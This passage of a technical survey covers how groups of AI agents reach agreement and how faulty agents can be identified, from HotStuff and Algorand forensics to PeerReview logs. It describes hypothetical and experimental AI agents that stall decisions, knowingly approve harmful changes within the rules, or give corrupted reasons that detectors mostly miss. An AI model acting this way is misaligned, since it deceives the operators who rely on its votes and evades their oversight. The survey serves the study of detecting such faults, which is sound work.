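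### How small design choices destroy evidence

Signed votes are not enough to identify a faulty agent if they omit information needed to check whether it followed the protocol. In HotStuff, an honest agent may give up its lock only for a more recent quorum, but votes in the version that Sheng and colleagues call HotStuff-null do not record which quorum the leader showed.

Suppose agents 1 to 5 sign the certificate for "approve" in round 1, and agents 3 to 7 sign the one for "reject" in round 3. Agent 3 leads all three rounds. There are again two explanations for why agents 3, 4 and 5 signed both certificates, although their signatures seem to show that they are at fault.

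If agents 3, 4 and 5 are Byzantine, they broke their locks. In round 2, agent 3 proposed "reject" and only agents 6 and 7 backed it, so no new quorum formed. In round 3, agents 4 and 5 voted for "reject" although agent 3 could show them only an outdated quorum.

If agents 1, 2 and 3 are Byzantine, agents 4 and 5 did nothing wrong. In this scenario, agents 1, 2 and 3 joined agents 6 and 7 in voting for "reject" in round 2, which made a quorum of five. Agent 3 withheld this quorum until round 3, then showed it only to agents 4 and 5, which correctly released their locks. Agents 1 and 2 now conceal their round 2 votes.

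Agents 1, 2, 6 and 7 hand over the same records in both histories. Agent 3 is the only culprit in both, so the investigator can convict at most one agent, compared with three under other versions of HotStuff. Sheng and colleagues add that a small change to the argument shows that even this one conviction is not guaranteed once t + 2 agents are Byzantine.

If agents 4 and 5 are honest, they can clear themselves by producing the quorum from round 2. But the investigator can't convict them for failing to produce it, because their answer may be late on a partially synchronous network.

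Algorand, a blockchain protocol for synchronous networks, loses the evidence in another way. Byzantine agents can withhold votes to exploit its rules for what an agent does when too few votes arrive. Algorand draws a random committee for each step, but the argument also holds if everyone votes. Suppose there are 100 agents in groups P, Q and R, with 32, 34 and 34 members. A decision needs 67 votes, which is two-thirds rounded up. The agents in R are Byzantine, and everyone starts out in favour of "approve".

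1. P and Q send their votes to everyone, but R sends its votes only to P. P counts 100 votes and decides "approve". Q counts 66, one too few.
2. The protocol tells agents without enough votes to keep "approve" for one more step and then to switch to "reject". Q is short of votes both times, so it switches. R switches too, claiming that it never heard from Q.
3. Q and R now have 68 votes for "reject", and they decide "reject".

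Honest agents in P and Q have decided differently, but an honest agent in R's position could have signed everything R signed. R's only fault was to withhold votes from Q and ignore Q's votes. In a second history, R is honest, and Q withheld votes from R and ignored R's votes. In both histories, Q and R each claim not to have heard from the other, and P's records are the same, so the investigator cannot convict anyone.

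### Synchronous protocols with n = 2t + 1

On a synchronous network, agreement protocols with signatures can tolerate any minority of Byzantine agents, so n can be as low as 2t + 1. A group of seven agents can tolerate three Byzantine members instead of two. The higher tolerance makes it harder to prove which agents are at fault when the protocol fails.

Sheng and colleagues are inconsistent about how much forensic support is possible when n = 2t + 1. In the abstract they call it "inherently nonexistent", but in the introduction they say that at most one agent can be identified. Their theorem, in an appendix, agrees with the introduction. For any agreement protocol with t below n/2, no one can guarantee proof against more than n − 2t agents if as many as n − t may be Byzantine. When n = 2t + 1, this rules out guaranteed proof against two or more agents, but it neither rules out nor guarantees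 proof against one.

Suppose seven agents run a protocol with t = 3. The protocol must still work when three agents are down, so agents 1 to 4 can decide "approve" without the rest, and agents 4 to 7 can decide "reject" the same way. If an outsider receives complete records of both decisions, those records could have come from either of two histories, and only agent 4 is guilty in both. In the first, agents 4 to 7 are Byzantine and pretended that agents 1 to 3 were down, while agent 4 also took part in the decision to approve. In the second, agents 1 to 4 are Byzantine and pretended that agents 5 to 7 were down, while agent 4 also took part in the decision to reject.

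As with PBFT without signatures, the honest agents in each history agree with each other, and the conflicting decision comes from Byzantine agents. The proof therefore covers the case where an outsider sees two conflicting results and cannot tell which agents are honest. It doesn't separately analyze disagreement between honest agents.

The limit of n − 2t also applies to protocols with a lower t. For seven agents and t = 2, the limit is three guaranteed culprits, which the added final vote in *As easy as ABC* already achieves. If a company switched its seven agents to a protocol that tolerates three faults, the number of guaranteed culprits would fall from three to at most one.

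### How large a coalition can be

Even with signed votes, PBFT guarantees proof of fault only with up to 2t Byzantine agents, or four out of seven. But Lewis-Pye, Neu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Accountable Liveness* that suitably designed protocols can identify culprits even if all but two agents are Byzantine.

To see how both can be true, suppose agents 1 and 2 are honest and the other five are Byzantine. Agent 1 receives a certificate for "approve" from round 1, signed by agents 1 to 5. Agent 2 receives a certificate for "reject" from round 3, signed by agents 3 to 7. They receive no other evidence about the conflict. Agents 3, 4 and 5 signed both certificates, but PBFT sometimes allows an honest agent to change its vote between rounds.

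The same two certificates could come from a history in which agents 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7 are Byzantine. These five can form a quorum without any honest agent. They voted for "reject" among themselves in round 2 and showed the result to agents 4 and 5, which properly changed their votes. Agents 1 and 2 now hand over only the two certificates and do not disclose round 2. The same could have happened with agent 4 or agent 5 in agent 3's place, so any one of agents 3, 4 and 5 may be innocent.

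PBFT is weak here because it lets agent 2 decide from a certificate alone. LibraBFT also requires the chain of blocks behind the certificate, so a coalition of any size cannot deceive an honest agent without handing over the evidence. The final vote in *As easy as ABC* avoids the problem because no honest agent may sign twice in the same vote.

### Why silence leaves so little evidence

Byzantine agents can also do damage by stalling, and experimenters have observed this in groups of language-model agents. If a third of the agents stop voting, the rest can't form a quorum, so the group can't reach a decision.

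An agent that equivocates signs two conflicting messages, and anyone can check the signatures years later. When an agent is accused of staying silent, the only evidence is the other agents' reports that they waited for its vote. Those agents may be lying, or the vote may still be on its way.

Records of who took part in a decision are also unreliable evidence of which agents failed to vote. In Tendermint, each block lists the votes that confirmed the previous block. Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi explain that the leader chooses which votes to list and needs to include only a quorum. A vote may be missing because the agent never sent it, because it arrived after the leader had enough, or because the leader left it out.

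Sheng and colleagues left stalling as an open problem and suggested looking for a weaker kind of proof, which might rely on an outside source of trust. *Accountable Liveness* provides a weaker proof, but it relies on assumptions about the network and the group instead of a trusted outsider. Its *certificate of guilt* against an agent consists of signed accusations from a majority of the group. Nobody can obtain such a certificate against an honest agent as long as the network is reliable often enough and the number of Byzantine agents stays below a chosen bound. An outsider who doubts either assumption has no reason to accept the certificate, but could still accept a pair of contradictory signatures as proof, because that proof doesn't depend on these assumptions.

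### A network that works most of the time

Accountability for stalling requires a deadline, because ordinary liveness requires only that the group decide eventually. A group that has been stuck for a month hasn't yet violated it. Lewis-Pye and colleagues count a request as stalled if, after a fixed time, more than t honest agents still have no decision on it.

They also need a network model between synchrony and partial synchrony. They prove that under partial synchrony, no protocol can hold agents accountable for stalling while keeping the usual fault tolerance. In a synchronous network, such accountability is hardly needed, because some protocols keep deciding even if almost all agents are Byzantine. Their model, *x-partial synchrony*, divides time into short periods and assumes that, in any sufficiently long stretch, messages arrive on time in all but a share x of the periods. Setting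 x = 0 gives a synchronous network, and x = 1 gives partial synchrony.

Lewis-Pye and colleagues consider these values plausible for the internet: tens of percent for x, seconds for the time limit on a punctual message, tens of seconds for a period, and tens of hours for a long stretch. The long stretch is also the deadline for a decision. If it were 24 hours, a request would count as stalled after a day, and the certificates could take another two days.

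This assumption implies that every message arrives within a day or so. The group could therefore run a synchronous protocol with a time limit of one day, and no coalition could stall it. But every decision would take on the order of days, even when nothing was wrong, and a single longer delay could break safety. The goal is a protocol that normally decides within seconds and stays safe however late messages are.

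### Blaming agents for missing votes

The protocol is a version of Tendermint with longer waits. Honest agents pass on every message they receive, so if messages arrive on time, an agent that has a message knows that everyone else will have it within the time limit. It can work out from its own records what another agent must have received, which votes that agent should have sent, and when those votes should have arrived. If a vote is overdue, the agent *blames* the sender.

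When all messages in a period arrive on time, no honest agent blames another. If the group makes no progress in such a period even under an honest leader, every honest agent blames the same set of at least n/3 Byzantine agents. A Byzantine leader could stall a round without that many agents being blamed. Each period therefore covers several rounds with randomly chosen leaders, so at least one leader is very likely to be honest. If fewer than half the agents are Byzantine, the probability that ten rounds all have Byzantine leaders is less than one in a thousand.

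The agents continually sign and share their records. When a group stalls, each agent applies the same rule to everyone's records and signs an accusation against every agent found faulty under that rule.

Suppose there are 300 agents, at most 120 of them are Byzantine, and x is 1/3. A decision needs more than 200 votes, so 100 silent agents can stall the group. A period is good if messages arrive on time and at least one leader is honest. Ignoring the small chance that a period's leaders are all Byzantine, at least two-thirds of the periods are good, but nobody knows which ones. In a bad period, the network may have cut off 100 honest agents, and the others may have blamed them.

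The rule works as follows:

1. For each period, list every agent that at least 180 agents blame. This is the number of honest agents if 120 are Byzantine.
2. Keep a period only if its list has at least 100 names and shares at least 80 of them with the lists of more than a third of all periods.
3. Convict every agent that appears on the lists of more than a third of the periods kept.

In a good period, only the Byzantine agents could blame an honest agent, and 120 accusers are too few to put it on the list. The list contains at least 100 names, all of them Byzantine. The lists from any two good periods are drawn from the same 120 agents at most, so they share at least 100 + 100 − 120 = 80 names. Every good period therefore matches at least two-thirds of all periods, and step 2 keeps it. Since step 2 removes only bad periods, bad periods still make up no more than a third of those that remain.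 An honest agent can be listed only in bad periods, so it is never on a large enough share of the lists to be convicted.

### How many agents the rule identifies

If b is the bound on the number of Byzantine agents, a stalled group is guaranteed to identify about this many:

b − ⌊(1 + x)(b − n/3) / (1 − x)⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. For n = 300, b = 120 and x = 1/3, the fraction is (4/3 × 20) / (2/3) = 40, so the group identifies about 80 agents.

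Counting the names on the lists gives the same answer. At least two-thirds of the kept periods are good and list at least 100 Byzantine agents each. Each of the other kept periods shares at least 80 names with some good period, so it lists at least 80 Byzantine agents. The average per kept period is therefore at least (2/3 × 100) + (1/3 × 80) = 93⅓ Byzantine agents. If the rule convicts c of the 120 Byzantine agents, those c can appear on every list, but each of the others appears on at most a third of the lists. The average is then at most c + (120 − c)/3, so c must be at least 80 for the average to reach 93⅓.

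The following table applies the formula to other values, again with 300 agents.

| Share of bad periods (x) | Up to 110 Byzantine | Up to 120 Byzantine | Up to 140 Byzantine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1/3 | 90 | 80 | 60 |
| 0.45 | 84 | 68 | 35 |

A larger coalition can keep more of its members from being identified because they can take turns being silent. With x = 1/3 and 120 Byzantine agents, no method could guarantee identifying more than 80 of them for this protocol. Suppose 80 agents are silent throughout, and three other groups of 20 are each silent for a different third of the time. At any time, 100 agents are silent, so the agents never reach a decision. Any one of the three groups may be honest agents whose messages the network delayed for a third of the time, which x = 1/3 allows. The other two groups and the 80 permanently silent agents would then be the 120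 Byzantine agents. Since any of the three groups could be the honest one, only the 80 are certain to be Byzantine.

Lewis-Pye and colleagues prove this limit for a broad class of protocols that includes PBFT, Tendermint and HotStuff. They conjecture that it holds for all protocols with the same safety and liveness guarantees.

### Where accountability for stalling ends

The method requires x to be below 1/2 and fewer than half of the agents to be Byzantine. Any other method that keeps the usual guarantees under partial synchrony needs the same limits.

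Suppose x = 1/2, and two groups of 100 agents seem to lose contact with everyone else, one for the first half of the time and the other for the second half. The two groups never hear from each other. Either the first group may have gone quiet deliberately before the network failed for the second, or the network may have failed for the first group before the second went quiet deliberately. Each explanation needs a bad network for only half the time, and the remaining 100 agents see the same messages in both.

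If half the agents are Byzantine, the faulty ones cannot always be identified, even when every message arrives on time. Suppose 150 agents in a group of 300 stop sending messages. To identify them, the other 150 must be able to produce certificates of their guilt. But 150 Byzantine agents could ignore messages from 150 honest ones and produce the same certificates against them, so the certificates cannot prove which half is faulty.

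This second limit rules out any such guarantee for a group of four, because it takes two agents to stall the group, and two is half. In a group of seven, it takes three, which is less than half, and with x = 1/3 the formula guarantees that the group will identify two of those three.

A certificate of guilt also does not show why an agent was silent. The method treats an agent that has crashed exactly like one that refuses to vote. It expects each vote at a fixed time, so it would blame a language model that regularly took too long to assess requests just as it would a saboteur.

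## Theorems on wrong decisions that break no rule

A decision can cause harm even when an investigator has every vote and finds each one signed, on time and consistent with the others. He and Yu call this the *Honest Quorum Problem*, in which enough honest agents to form a quorum approve the same invalid request. Their paper is a July 2026 preprint from OpenKedge, a company that works on controls for AI agents that change live systems. It contains proofs and a plan for measurements, but no experimental results.

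In their model, each signed vote identifies the round, the request, the state of the system and the evidence package the agents received. Votes count towards the same certificate only if all four match, so the agents cannot have accidentally approved different versions of the request.

### Why agreement does not make a decision valid

One counterexample proves that agreement does not imply a valid decision. Suppose seven agents with a quorum of five receive a harmful request, and none is Byzantine. Agents 1 to 5 misjudge it and each sign one approval, while agents 6 and 7 abstain. The five approvals form a valid certificate. A consensus protocol that accepts valid certificates can adopt this one, and all seven agents then record the same wrong decision.

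In simple cases, consensus protocols guard against wrong decisions with a test supplied by the application, and honest agents vote only for requests that pass it. Researchers call this *external validity*, and it works if every honest agent can run the test and gets the same answer. He and Yu consider requests for which such a test would require too many resources, depend too much on context or be too hard to specify. A language model judges these requests instead, and its judgement can be wrong.

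He and Yu prove that no rule for counting votes, such as requiring unanimity or giving some agents more weight, is enough by itself to solve this. Like the proofs about untraceable faults, their argument compares two histories with identical records. Any useful rule accepts at least one set of signed votes. Suppose it accepts the approvals of A, B and C for the deployment account's write access. In one history, a second safeguard keeps the account away from the system's controls, so the change is harmless. In the other, that safeguard has failed, and nothing in the evidence package shows it. The votes are the same, so the rule accepts the request both times.

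If nothing limits the honest agents' mistakes, they may approve the invalid request every time, and it then passes with certainty. The theorem depends largely on this lack of a limit. It shows that a guarantee has to rest on something besides the votes, not that voting is useless. He and Yu list four options: a test that always gives the right answer, a trusted verifier, independent evidence that the request is valid, or a limit on how many honest agents approve an invalid request together.

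### How many wrong approvals a quorum can absorb

A limit on joint mistakes leads to exact conditions for the quorum. Let e be the largest number of honest agents that approve the same invalid request. Let u be the largest number of honest agents whose votes are lost when a request is valid, because they reject it, abstain, answer too late or misidentify it. With n agents, at most t of them Byzantine, a quorum of q votes must satisfy:

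- **q > t + e**, so that no invalid request passes. All t Byzantine agents and e honest ones may approve it, and together they must fall short of a quorum.
- **2q − n > t**, so that any two quorums share an honest agent and two conflicting decisions cannot both pass.
- **q ≤ n − t − u**, so that valid requests do pass. The Byzantine agents may all stay silent and u honest votes may be lost, so the remaining votes must be enough.

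In a group of ten agents, up to three of which may be Byzantine, preventing conflicting decisions requires 2q > 13, so the quorum q must be at least seven. Guaranteeing that valid requests are approved requires a quorum of at most 7 − u, where u is the number of honest votes lost. The quorum must therefore be exactly seven, and the guarantee holds only if no honest vote is lost. Blocking invalid requests requires 7 > 3 + e, where e is the number of honest agents that wrongly approve the same request, so e can be at most three. If a fourth honest agent wrongly approves, the three Byzantine agents can complete the quorum. To guarantee approval of valid requests despite one lost honest vote, the group would need twelve agents and a quorum of eight.

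With four agents, a quorum of three and t = 1, the group can tolerate only one wrong approval by an honest agent. In the permission case, B was Byzantine and both A and C wrongly approved, exceeding that limit.

Wrong approvals do not affect the condition against conflicting decisions, because an agent that misjudges a request still votes only once. He and Yu's approach therefore needs fewer agents than deVadoss and Artzt's, which treats every mistaken agent as Byzantine. For t = 3 and e = 3, deVadoss and Artzt's approach would require a group that tolerates six Byzantine agents, which takes 19 agents instead of ten.

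The value of e is hard to determine. He and Yu define it as a limit that holds with a chosen probability, and propose estimating it by testing the group on requests whose right answers are known. Ruling out rare failures takes many tests. If a group handles 500 harmful requests without wrongly approving any, the company can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.6%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, it would need about three million harmful requests with no wrong approvals.

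Even then, the estimate applies only to requests like those in the tests. An attacker who knows the agents' weaknesses can choose requests that exploit them. He and Yu also want companies to repeat the tests whenever a model, document source or tool changes, and at least every 30 days or so.

### When copies of one model make the same mistake

Suppose each of seven agents wrongly approves 5% of harmful requests. If their mistakes are independent, five or more agents approve the same harmful request about six times in a million. Now suppose the agents are copies of one model, and all of them misread as harmless a type of request that makes up 1% of the harmful ones. Each agent may still be wrong 5% of the time overall, but the group approves at least 10,000 of every million harmful requests.

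He and Yu prove this in general. If the copies can form a quorum by themselves, the probability of a wrong approval is at least the probability of the event that makes them all go wrong. Adding copies does not lower this minimum, so a hundred copies of the model would wrongly approve the same 1%.

An engineer who measures only how often pairs of agents err together could easily miss such an event. Imagine two groups of three agents. In the first group, four outcomes are equally likely: no agent is wrong, or exactly two are, which can be any of the three pairs. In the second group, the four equally likely outcomes are that all three agents are wrong, or that exactly one is, which can be any of the three. In both groups, each agent is wrong half the time, and any two are wrong together a quarter of the time. But all three are wrong together a quarter of the time in the second group and never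 in the first.

Using different models may help, but the company has to test whether it does. He and Yu point to an experiment by Knight and Leveson (1986) in which separately written versions of a program failed together. They also cite recent work on language models. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues (2026) found that polling several answers can be no more truthful than taking one, and can amplify misconceptions the models share. Turkmen and colleagues (2026) found that the benefit of majority voting levels off in a way it would not if errors were independent. Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that errors in generated code clustered, although mixing models made the results more robust. None of these studies gives a value of e for a particular group of voting agents.

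He and Yu illustrate the possible value of diversity with invented figures for two groups of seven agents, both with t = 1. In the group of identical copies, e is 5 and u is 2. This group needs a quorum of seven to keep out invalid requests but a quorum of at most four to let valid ones through, so no quorum works. In the mixed group, e is 2 and u is 1, and a quorum of five meets every condition. Whether real groups differ this much is an open question.

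If seven copies of a model equivocate by signing conflicting votes, each copy is a separate culprit, because each has its own key and an investigator can prove which keys signed them. But if all seven misjudge a request for the same reason, their votes reflect one mistake. Swapping one copy for another would have changed nothing, and expelling one leaves the same weakness in the rest, so the investigator needs to find what the copies had in common.

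Agents can also make the same mistake because they share an input. He and Yu warn that a poisoned document or an outdated snapshot of the system can mislead agents built on quite different models. The investigator should then look at who supplied it. If six copies of a model reject a request and the seventh approves it, the shared model is a poor explanation by itself. The cause is probably something specific to the seventh, such as its prompt, its documents or the randomness with which language models generate answers.

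### Grading each voter's responsibility

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a measure of each voter's responsibility for the outcome. A voter on the winning side has responsibility 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other votes that would have to change for that voter's own vote to decide the outcome. In an 11–0 majority decision, five other votes would have to change to make it 6–5, so each voter has responsibility 1/6. In a 6–5 decision, each of the six winning voters has responsibility 1.

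The grades measure how close each vote came to being decisive. They are not shares of the blame, since eleven voters with 1/6 each add up to almost 2. In the permission case, the request needed all three approvals it got, so A, B and C each have responsibility 1. If D had wrongly approved too, each agent's responsibility would have been 1/2. Agents who vote for a wrong decision therefore get lower grades when the vote is unanimous than when it is narrow.

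The method gives a clearer answer about copies if the shared model also counts as a possible cause. Suppose all eleven copies of a model approve a request that a different model would have rejected. Each vote still has responsibility 1/6, but the choice of model has responsibility 1, because changing that choice alone would have reversed the decision.

Chockler and Halpern define *blame* separately, as the average responsibility an agent would have across the situations it considered possible when it acted. Agent A believed the change was harmless, so its blame for the harm would be close to zero. Agent C expected the harm, so its blame would be much higher. This matches intuition, but an investigator can calculate blame only by knowing what each agent believed, and can't infer that from their identical votes.

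### Outcomes for which nobody is responsible

*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) defines responsibility as all-or-nothing. An agent is responsible for an outcome if, at some point in the process, it could have guaranteed the opposite outcome whatever the others did. A *responsibility gap* is an outcome for which no agent is responsible. *Diffusion of responsibility* means that at least two agents are responsible for the same outcome.

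If three agents vote simultaneously by majority and approve a harmful request, none of them is responsible, because any two can outvote the third whatever it does. This holds even for a 2–1 decision, in which either agent in the majority could have reversed the result by changing its vote, because neither could have known or controlled how the others would vote.

If the agents vote in turn and can see earlier votes, who is responsible, if anyone, depends on the order of the votes. Suppose agent 1 rejects the request, and agents 2 and 3 approve it. Agents 2 and 3 are both responsible, because each could have guaranteed rejection by casting the second vote against the request. But if agents 1 and 2 approve first, nobody is responsible. Agent 1 could not have stopped the other two from approving the request, agent 2 could not have stopped agent 3 from supplying the second approval, and agent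 3 voted after the request already had the two approvals it needed.

The table lists every way the request can pass. The last column applies Chockler and Halpern's measure to simultaneous votes.

| Votes of agents 1, 2 and 3 | Responsible if they vote simultaneously | Responsible if they vote in turn | Graded responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve, approve, approve | Nobody | Nobody | 1/2 each |
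| Approve, approve, reject | Nobody | Nobody | 1 for agents 1 and 2 |
| Approve, reject, approve | Nobody | Agent 3 | 1 for agents 1 and 3 |
| Reject, approve, approve | Nobody | Agents 2 and 3 | 1 for agents 2 and 3 |

Only one of these cases leaves exactly one agent responsible when the agents vote in turn. In that case, agent 3 faces a tie and can settle it either way. Naumov and Tao call an agent in this position a *dictator* at that point. A process is an *elected dictatorship* if some agent, not necessarily the same one each time, becomes a dictator however the process unfolds.

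Naumov and Tao prove that a process has no responsibility gaps exactly when it is an elected dictatorship. The theorem covers yes-or-no decisions in which everyone knows what happened in earlier steps, and it allows simultaneous votes within a step. Their example is a dean who can approve a proposal, reject it, or leave it to a committee of three. No committee member is responsible, but the dean is responsible for every outcome, because the dean could have decided the other way. By the same reasoning, an operator who can settle a request personally or pass it to a group of AI agents remains responsible for what the group decides.

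*Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) instead studies processes in which agents act one at a time and know all earlier actions. Any such process without diffusion of responsibility must be an elected dictatorship, and if there are only two agents, one of them must be a dictator from the start. The theorem does not extend to simultaneous votes, because a simultaneous majority vote has no dictator but never makes two agents responsible, as the table shows.

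An elected dictatorship can still have diffusion of responsibility. In the paper's model of the US Constitution, Congress can always get its way, since it can reject a bill or override a veto. If the president vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override, both are responsible for the bill's failure, because either could have made it law.

These theorems matter less if a company is worried only about harmful approvals, because giving every agent a veto removes that gap without creating a dictator. Naumov and Tao describe the launch rule for certain American nuclear missiles, which requires two officers to turn their keys at the same time. Each officer can prevent a launch, so each is responsible if one happens. If the launch fails because an officer refuses, nobody is responsible, since neither officer could have guaranteed a launch alone. For AI agents, a veto has the further drawback that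 one silent agent can block every request.

A responsibility gap can also remain when agents vote in turn. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) gives the example of a clemency petition that needs the support of both a state board and the governor. If the board refuses first, the governor cannot save the prisoner, but the board could not have guaranteed clemency without the governor, so nobody is responsible for the execution, even if the prisoner proves innocent.

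Jiang and Naumov study responsibility only for outcomes that violate a given constraint, and they report that many non-trivial processes avoid both gaps and diffusion in this setting. They also prove that checking a process described by a logical formula for either problem is computationally hard. A computer can still check a small group by going through every combination of votes, since seven agents that each vote yes or no produce only 128.

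The gap theorem also assumes that only two outcomes are possible and that agents know what happened earlier, which limits what it implies for AI agents. It fails when there is a third outcome, such as passing the request to a human, because an agent may then be able to prevent each outcome without being able to force any of them. It needs adjustment when agents don't know what happened earlier. Suppose Bob must pick one of two straws without knowing which is short, and he picks the short one. Naumov and Tao do not hold him responsible, because he could not have known which choice would save him. With such hidden information, a process avoids gaps if some agent always reaches a point where it knows how to bring about either outcome, though a slightly weaker condition is also enough.

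The definition is open to dispute. It draws on the principle that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued against in 1969. He held that someone who willingly does wrong is responsible even if a hidden bystander would have forced them to do it anyway. Likewise, an agent that knowingly approves a harmful change may deserve blame even if two others would have approved it without its vote.

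### A misaligned agent that votes within the rules

Agent C in the permission case approved a change it knew was harmful, yet its vote looks just like agent A's honest mistake, because the signature proves how an agent voted but not why.

An agent like C may never need to break a rule. Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, found such a case in tests of their own protocol. Ten agents had to judge whether the evidence supported a claim about climate change, and the experimenters controlled two of them as attackers. Five of the eight honest agents found the evidence insufficient, and three found that it supported the claim. Both attackers voted "support", which tied the vote at 5–5. The protocol broke ties in favour of "support" and required only five votes for a certificate. The group therefore certified "support", which was wrong according to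 both the honest agents' majority and the dataset's label.

The two attackers each cast one permitted vote, and three honest agents voted the same way. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives all five a responsibility of 1, because any one of them would have broken the tie by voting differently. The experimenters knew which two were attackers because they had put them there, but an investigator with only the votes could not have distinguished them from the three honest agents.

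Xu and colleagues fixed the flaw by refusing to certify ties. A stricter rule requires the winning answer to lead by more than t votes. That answer must then also lead among the honest agents, because t Byzantine votes cannot account for the whole lead. On 50 tasks, the stricter rule reduced the share of tasks the group decided from 90% to 72%, and from 92% to 64% when attackers could read the honest votes first. The rule protects only the honest agents' most common answer, which may be wrong.

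If agents must give reasons for their votes, an investigator can examine the reasons as well as the votes. Xu and colleagues tested whether software could recognize attackers that voted like the honest agents but gave corrupted reasons. One method used a language model to compare the meaning of the reasons. With the threshold set to flag 5% of honest agents, it caught between 0% and 8% of the attacks. A simpler method that compared the wording caught between 38% and 80%. The sample was 200 attacks and 400 honest answers.

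Comparing meanings worked badly because honest agents gave such varied reasons that the corrupted ones did not stand out. When Xu and colleagues imposed a tighter format, the honest answers varied about twenty times less, and the attacks became easier to separate from them. This last result comes from a pilot study with only eight tasks.

Even the better method would be weak evidence against a particular agent. Suppose 1% of 10,000 votes come with corrupted reasons. The method would catch 80 of those 100 votes, but it would also flag 5% of the 9,900 honest ones, so about six in seven flagged votes (495 of 575) would be honest. The test was also about corrupted reasons, whereas a misaligned agent can give the same reasons as an honest but mistaken agent.

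An investigator may learn more from a series of votes than from a single vote. If C's mistakes keep favouring the same account, chance becomes an unlikely explanation. But an ambiguous clause in the policy could produce the same pattern, as could a bias from training that C shares with every other copy of its model. The investigator can test these explanations, for example by giving the same requests to another copy with a clearer policy. The result would support an inference about C's aims but would not prove that C is culpable.

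### Turning bad votes into provable violations

A company can make some bad votes provable by adding an outside check. Suppose the protocol forbids agents to approve any request that gives a deployment account write access to the production system. A program can check for this and always gives the same answer for the same request. An honest agent must run the program and reject any request that fails. If an agent signs an approval for such a request, an outsider can run the program, check the signature and prove that the agent broke the protocol. Agents A and C would both be Byzantine under this rule, although neither equivocated.

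The proof requires each signed vote to identify the request, the state of the system and the version of the rule, and somebody must keep the originals. The agents must also run the same version of the program. He and Yu give the example of access policies containing wildcards, symbols that stand for many possible names. A wildcard may cover different files in different software versions. An agent could then approve a request that passed its own check, and an outsider running another version would wrongly find the agent guilty.

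One objection to this remedy is that a program that can recognize a forbidden request can also block it before any agent votes, so the votes add little protection against that kind of mistake. The votes can still help identify faulty agents, because approving a request the program has already rejected is evidence of a fault and does no damage. A company could also submit forbidden requests on purpose to see which agents approve them.

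The agents then vote only on requests for which nobody can write such a program, so the check does not help with those votes. Running a slow but reliable test after the damage is done may show that the decision was wrong, but it proves that an agent broke the protocol only if the protocol required the agent to run the test before voting.

A company can still impose rules on how agents reach their judgements, such as requiring each agent to run certain tests, sign the results and attach them to its vote. If a test always gives the same result on the same input, an outsider who repeats it and gets a different result can prove that the agent reported the result falsely. But an agent that reports every test correctly and then draws the wrong conclusion has broken no rule. The outsider also cannot distinguish A's misreading from C's hidden aim by repeating the tests.

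## Prototype systems that record evidence about agents

The proofs described so far work only if somebody has kept the right signed messages. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system that makes every agent keep these messages and has other agents check them regularly. The system works with almost any program that always gives the same output for the same inputs. It can also prove that a single agent is faulty when nobody disagrees about a decision, which accountable agreement does not guarantee.

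### How PeerReview catches a faulty agent

Each agent keeps a log of every message it sends and receives. Each entry includes a hash calculated from the entry's content and the previous entry's hash, so changing an old entry changes all the later hashes. When an agent sends a message, it signs the number and hash of the new log entry and attaches this signed statement, called an *authenticator*. The authenticator commits the agent to everything in its log up to that entry. The recipient acknowledges the message with an authenticator from its own log.

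Each agent has several *witnesses*, often other members of the group, which check it as follows:

1. Agents that receive an authenticator forward it to the sender's witnesses.
2. A witness asks the sender for all log entries between the earliest and latest authenticators it holds. If the sender has kept a single unaltered log, these entries produce the hashes in all the authenticators.
3. The witness runs a *reference implementation*, a trusted copy of the software that the sender should be running. It feeds this copy the inputs from the log and compares the outputs with the logged ones.

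In the permission case, agent B sent D a rejection, lost the record of it in a restart, and then approved the same request. Under PeerReview, D would have received an authenticator with the rejection. If B then gave a witness its new log, the missing rejection would prove to anyone that B was faulty. If B had kept a complete log, the witness would have had to replay it. The replay would show that correct software does not send the second vote, unless the reference implementation had the same bug.

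PeerReview labels an agent *exposed* if there is proof of a fault, *suspected* if the agent hasn't acknowledged a message or answered a witness, and *trusted* otherwise. It never exposes an honest agent, and a suspected agent can clear itself at any time by responding.

PeerReview is sure to catch a Byzantine agent only if at least one of that agent's witnesses is honest. In a group of seven with at most two Byzantine agents, two witnesses per agent are enough. When several Byzantine agents pass on the effects of a fault, PeerReview guarantees only that at least one of them will be exposed or permanently suspected.

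Certainty requires many more witnesses in large groups. If up to 100 of 1,000 machines may be Byzantine, each machine needs 100 witnesses. But an operator who accepts a one-in-1,000 chance that some machine has only Byzantine witnesses can assign each machine six randomly chosen witnesses, according to the formula from Haeberlen and colleagues.

In tests on a network file server, the system increased the time for an empty request from 0.08 to about 1.6 milliseconds, mostly because of the signatures. With two witnesses per server, each server could handle only about a third as many requests, because it also had to replay the requests of two others. In a test of an email service using a day of real traffic from 25 users, average traffic rose from 18 to 80.5 kilobits per second with five witnesses per machine.

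Haeberlen and colleagues also introduced faults on purpose. Three email machines that held the copies of a stored object falsely claimed that it didn't exist, and PeerReview exposed them after their first false answer. In a video network with 100 viewers, each viewer was supposed to pass on part of the stream. A viewer could watch everything and pass on nothing when the network ran without PeerReview, but once PeerReview was in use, the others cut off a viewer that refused to pass anything on. A viewer that passed on data only when challenged sent more than it would have if it had cooperated.

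### Which faults any such system can detect

In *The Fault Detection Problem*, Haeberlen and Kuznetsov ask which faults are detectable in general when the only evidence is signed messages showing what agents sent and received. They prove that a detection system can handle two classes of faults. In a *commission fault*, an agent sends something no honest agent would have sent. In an *omission fault*, it fails to send something an honest agent would have sent.

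Other faults are undetectable because the honest agents' observations are consistent with everyone being honest, or because they show that some agent is faulty but not whether it is one of the suspects. Even a detectable fault may not be traceable to a single agent. Suppose F and H each send D a number from 1 to 10, and D adds them and sends K the total. K receives 23, which is more than the maximum of 20. F may have sent 18, or D may have added wrongly, so K knows only that at least one of F, H and D is faulty. A PeerReview log could narrow this down, because D could produce the signed numbers it received.

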